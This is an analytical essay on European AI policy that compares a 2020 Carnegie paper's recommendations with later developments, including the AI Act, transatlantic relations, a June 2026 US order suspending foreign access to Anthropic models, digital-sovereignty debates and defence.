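Another problem with this argument is that the Act applies to American and Chinese AI sold in Europe, so a European customer who wants a compliant product doesn't have to buy a European one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought customers might treat EU compliance as a sign of quality, but this would help any company that complies, including Google. European developers could still gain if they found compliance cheaper or understood the rules better, though the opposite may be true for small companies without legal departments.

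Investors put much more money into American AI than into European AI in 2025, which is weak evidence against the idea that European trustworthiness will earn a large premium. They may be wrong, or may care more about other things.

### Whether regulation caused Europe's lag

Europe lagged in AI investment before either the GDPR or the AI Act applied, so the simplest version of the claim that regulation caused the lag is wrong. North America already had about 5.5 times Europe's AI investment in 2016. The EU adopted the GDPR in April of that year and applied it from May 2018, and the AI Act came much later. Investors could have seen the GDPR coming, but it can hardly explain a gap that large in the year it was adopted.

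Either law could have widened the gap, which was nearly fourteenfold by 2025 on a somewhat different measure. The GDPR would most plausibly have done so in the way the Carnegie paper describes, by leaving companies with less data and higher legal costs. The AI Act would most plausibly have done so by creating uncertainty. Companies haven't yet had to meet its high-risk duties, but a startup building hiring software has had to plan for them while the technical standards were unfinished. The delay gives the startup more time but also prolongs the uncertainty.

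Britain offers a rough test of whether the AI Act discourages investment, because it left the EU and did not adopt the act. In 2018 it attracted about as much AI investment as the five largest other EU countries combined. In 2025 the rest of Europe attracted about two and a half times as much as Britain. These comparisons cover different groups of countries, so they don't prove that the EU gained ground, but they give no sign that staying outside the AI Act helped Britain. The case against privacy law is harder to dismiss, because Britain kept the GDPR's main rules and this comparison can't show their effect.

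Critics' better argument against the Act is that Europe is already behind, and a law that is hard to apply could hold it back further, whether or not the Act caused the lag. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, called the law "messy" in an interview with Axios. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, found significant practical hurdles even before the first provisions took full effect. High fixed costs of compliance would also favour the large American companies that Europe wants to compete with.

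The Act's defenders reply that leaving AI unregulated would also cause problems. People harmed by AI often can't see how it affected them and have little power to challenge it, so The Brussels Times doubts that market forces alone would produce trustworthy AI. The economic defence is that without EU action, companies might have had to follow different AI laws in each of the 27 member states, and such fragmentation was the paper's main explanation for Europe's weakness. This seems to be the strongest argument for a common EU law, though it doesn't justify any particular duty in it.

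### Standards, citizens' trust and global engagement

The recommendation to lead on standards and regulations has had mixed results. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law, but it has been slow with the technical standards. The paper had named setting global technical standards as one of Europe's greatest strengths. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that standards from other bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American agency NIST, could also spread worldwide. If companies have already built their systems around those, a late European standard will have less influence.

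To build citizens' trust, Brattberg and colleagues particularly wanted governments to be open about their own use of AI. The Act's high-risk list includes uses in law enforcement and border control, but the duties for those uses now start in December 2027. People are more likely to notice the chatbot disclosures and labels that began in August 2026. As of late that month, according to Axios, the AI Office could demand information from companies but had not acted against any for misconduct.

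The EU also dropped a proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation. The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to prove in court that an AI system had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU had by then extended its product liability rules to software, so victims still have some remedies, but they lost the measure designed for cases where it is hard to see how an AI system reached its decision.

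The paper recommended starting global engagement with like-minded countries such as Japan and working through international bodies. The clearest result is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024. Its general principles on human rights and democracy leave countries much more freedom than the AI Act does. The EU also faces organised opposition to its rules outside Europe. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) urges countries in the Global South not to copy these rules, arguing that they would slow technology adoption, constrain local companies and entrench the dominance of Western ones.

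## The case for Europe going its own way

Even if Europe can't match American investment or get other countries to adopt its rules, it could try to depend less on foreign technology. Brattberg and colleagues supported a cautious version of this, with a distinctive European approach to AI and more capacity at home but no break from foreign suppliers or the United States.

### What the 2020 paper advised

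"Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?" warned that pursuing "technological sovereignty at all costs" could help unravel the world economy. It argued that, at most, the United States or China could go it completely alone. Europe had few large digital companies, so cutting itself off from global supply chains would be inefficient. European developers also needed good data from around the world, which the pandemic had made more obvious. For similar reasons, the paper opposed high walls around the digital single market.

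"Europe and AI" warns against a "third way" between the United States and China in its recommendation on transatlantic dialogue. It argues that Europe should agree on common, or at least complementary, AI principles with the United States and other democracies rather than place itself halfway between Washington and Beijing. It does not object to Europe having its own rules. It suggests a transatlantic working group of officials, companies and civil society, possibly with Japan, and urges both sides to settle their disputes over privacy, technology taxes and tariffs.

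This advice only works if Washington wants to cooperate. Brattberg and colleagues reported fruitful exchanges with the first Trump administration, but thought a Democratic one would probably be keener. They didn't discuss what Europe should do if a later president lost interest.

### Dialogue with Washington and its end

The paper was right about the Democrats. In June 2021, five months after Joe Biden took office, the EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior ministers and commissioners. One of its working groups covered technology standards, including AI. In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap for measuring whether AI is trustworthy, and later added a shared list of definitions. This was close to what the paper had recommended, but the council made no binding rules, and the EU wrote the AI Act on its own. The council last met in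 April 2024, and the second Trump administration did not revive it.

A friendly US administration didn't guarantee Europe's supply of chips either. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

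By then, relations had worsened in other ways. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "excessive regulation" of AI. In August, Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December, the United States banned Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country over his part in the EU's law on online platforms. The 2020 paper quotes his call for technological sovereignty. This pressure was mostly about platforms and taxes, and much less about the AI Act.

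It is hard to tell how far the EU gave way to pressure. In the interview *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025), Csernatoni saw the EU's decision to drop the AI liability directive as an attempt to placate both industry and the Trump administration. The Commission gave a different reason. It adopted the plan to withdraw the directive on the day of Vance's speech, so the speech can't have been the cause, though earlier pressure could have been.

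### From a "third way" to a "third pathway"

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) called for a "dynamic third pathway" between regulation and innovation. It would combine strict rules with an ambitious industrial policy that pays for infrastructure and supports European AI companies. This does not reverse the "third way" in Carnegie's 2020 paper, which concerned a different choice, between the United States and China. Europe could follow the new pathway and still work closely with Washington.

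The view of the United States did change. The 2020 paper advised against overemphasizing digital sovereignty. In 2025 Csernatoni wrote that sovereignty over critical infrastructure was "not a luxury but a necessity", citing reports that Washington was willing to use its control over the Starlink satellite network to pressure Ukraine. Csernatoni also thought it was no longer far-fetched that the United States might withhold spare parts from European allies or disable their weapons.

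The main worry about regulation also changed from too much to too little. In 2025 Csernatoni thought complaints about the GDPR might be overstated and was more worried that the EU was deregulating.

Both papers attribute Europe's weakness to fragmented markets and low investment, and both conclude that rules alone won't make Europe competitive. Csernatoni also continued to favour international cooperation, saying in the interview that going it alone "has downsides" for research on quantum technology. Some of the differences may come from Csernatoni's 2020 co-authors rather than from changes of mind.

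The 2025 paper's main proposal for infrastructure is EuroStack, an initiative to build European capacity in areas including chips, data, computing and connectivity. India's public digital infrastructure partly inspired it. In March 2025, nearly a hundred industry leaders, from small software companies to Airbus, supported an open letter calling for this kind of industrial strategy. Europe would start from a weak position. Csernatoni reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 percent.

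### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was only for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government cited national security. Anthropic believed the concern was that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and thought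 the problem was too minor to justify a recall.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

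Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

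### What the shutdown says about dependence

The shutdown showed that Washington can cut European users off from a leading AI model overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that the American "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

The episode is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any European company could have relied on it, and its users could go back to older models. The order also covered all foreigners, and there is no sign that Washington was using it to get something from Europe. A long cut-off of models that banks and hospitals use every day would do far more harm. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, warned of serious economic damage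 in such a case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Europeans may also have been lucky that Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. Because it couldn't, the order cut off American customers too, which probably gave Washington more reason to resolve the matter quickly. If AI companies start verifying nationality, a future order could affect foreigners alone and last longer.

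### Whether Europe should build or bargain

The European Commission said the shutdown further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". European researchers agreed it was a wake-up call but disagreed about the response. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. The French council also wanted Europe to have its own frontier research and enough computing power to support it.

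Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He wanted it to secure access to them through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned of Europe becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires", but he also called for a smart strategy of cooperation.

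Contracts alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. Hosting the models in European data centres would not have helped either, since the order covered foreigners everywhere. Röttger's plan therefore depends mostly on the trade threats. Europe has some leverage, above all through ASML's chipmaking machines, but using it could provoke retaliation from the US, whose companies run most of Europe's cloud services.

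Building at home also has problems, starting with cost. Csernatoni cites a Bertelsmann Stiftung estimate that complete digital independence would take 300 billion euros over ten years, partly from private investors. That is only about a fifth more than American private investors put into AI in 2025, and it is supposed to cover everything from battery materials to business software. It would probably not be enough to keep up with the best American models as well.

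Chips are another obstacle, because Europe buys its most advanced AI ones from American companies and the US government could restrict the supply even if the models were European. Geiping added that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. This is a much gloomier view of the company than Science|Business took in 2025. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe would need several providers of its own, because it can't count on companies to keep publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

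The best argument for openness is that if European companies gave up American models before they had good replacements, they would do to themselves what Washington did in June, and for longer.

A more modest goal would be to have a backup. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy described digital sovereignty as being able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. European companies could use the best American models in normal times and keep European or open-weight ones ready for emergencies. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The backup would be worse but good enough for many everyday tasks. This seems the most convincing case for sovereignty, and it is compatible with the 2020 paper's warning against pursuing sovereignty regardless of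 the drawbacks.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's main legislative proposal for reducing this dependence is the Cloud and AI Development Act. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the act is meant to address the EU's lack of computing capacity and its reliance on foreign cloud and AI providers. The Commission published its sovereignty proposals ten days before the shutdown, according to DigiconAsia, so the shutdown did not prompt the act, but it did strengthen the officials who wanted binding rules instead of voluntary pledges.

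The Act was still a proposal in late November 2026. Parliament had presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026).

The proposal's sovereignty rules would create four levels of assurance for cloud services and require risk assessments to guide what public bodies buy. Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue almost the opposite in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), saying it is more likely to preserve the status quo. They mainly object that it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. This is a good point, because a provider with excellent security can still have to switch off its service if the US government orders it to.

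Both complaints can be true. The Act could burden foreign providers with new requirements without moving much business to European ones. It also would not have prevented the June shutdown, because rules about which cloud services governments buy can't produce a European equivalent of Fable 5.

### Supply chains and dual-use technology

Brattberg and colleagues wanted the EU to reduce its dependence on others without leaving global supply chains. The EU has stayed in those supply chains but has had much less success in reducing its dependence. It still relies on American cloud services and chips, and most of its larger plans, including the gigafactories, are unfinished.

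On dual-use technology, "Europe and AI" was mainly concerned about China. It recommended that the EU's new system for screening foreign investments treat AI as a critical sector, and that partnerships with Chinese companies and research bodies get more scrutiny. In October 2023 the Commission listed ten technologies critical to Europe's economic security and named AI as one of the four most urgent. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to require every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive fields, including AI. This is one of the recommendations the EU has followed most closely.

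But investment screening only stops unwanted buyers. It can't stop a foreign government from withdrawing its own country's technology, as happened in June 2026. It also doesn't settle which AI systems count as dual-use. In 2025 Csernatoni was still asking for common EU criteria, along with matching export controls and checks on the technology's end users.

### Defence

In 2020 Brattberg and colleagues complained that the European military debate was neglecting AI. They feared European forces would fall behind and no longer be able to operate alongside American ones. They wanted the European Defence Fund to pay for AI projects and Europe to develop military doctrine for using AI.

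The fund started in 2021 with about 8 billion euros for seven years. It reserves 4 to 8 percent of that, or at most 640 million euros, for disruptive technologies, although its other projects can also involve AI. According to the 2020 paper, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to spend up to 2 billion dollars on new AI programmes over five years. Doctrine is still mainly a matter for national governments and NATO.

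Military AI is getting much more attention, mostly because of the war in Ukraine. In a March 2025 white paper on defence, the EU warned that Europe had limited time to take the lead in military AI and robotics. Csernatoni points to Helsing, a German company whose software helps guide drones in Ukraine and which has teamed up with Mistral to develop battlefield AI. Venture capitalists, who used to avoid defence companies, have started to invest in them.

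The AI Act does not cover military uses, and governments led by France also secured an exemption for national security. Csernatoni accepts that Europe needs military AI but asks how the EU can promote human-centric AI abroad while leaving these uses outside its main AI law. The Commission's white paper already had this gap.

### Cooperation with Britain

The paper suggested letting British universities and researchers take part in EU-funded projects, as Israel's already did. Britain and the EU signed a trade deal in December 2020, but a dispute over Northern Ireland held up the research agreement, and Britain joined the EU's Horizon Europe research programme only in January 2024. It joined the EU's supercomputing partnership a few months later.

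Brattberg and colleagues feared that different regulations in Britain and the EU would make it harder to collaborate and share data. But British privacy rules stayed close enough to the GDPR for the EU to allow personal data to flow freely to Britain from 2021. Research cooperation also continued, even though Britain sided with the United States in February 2025 in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration.
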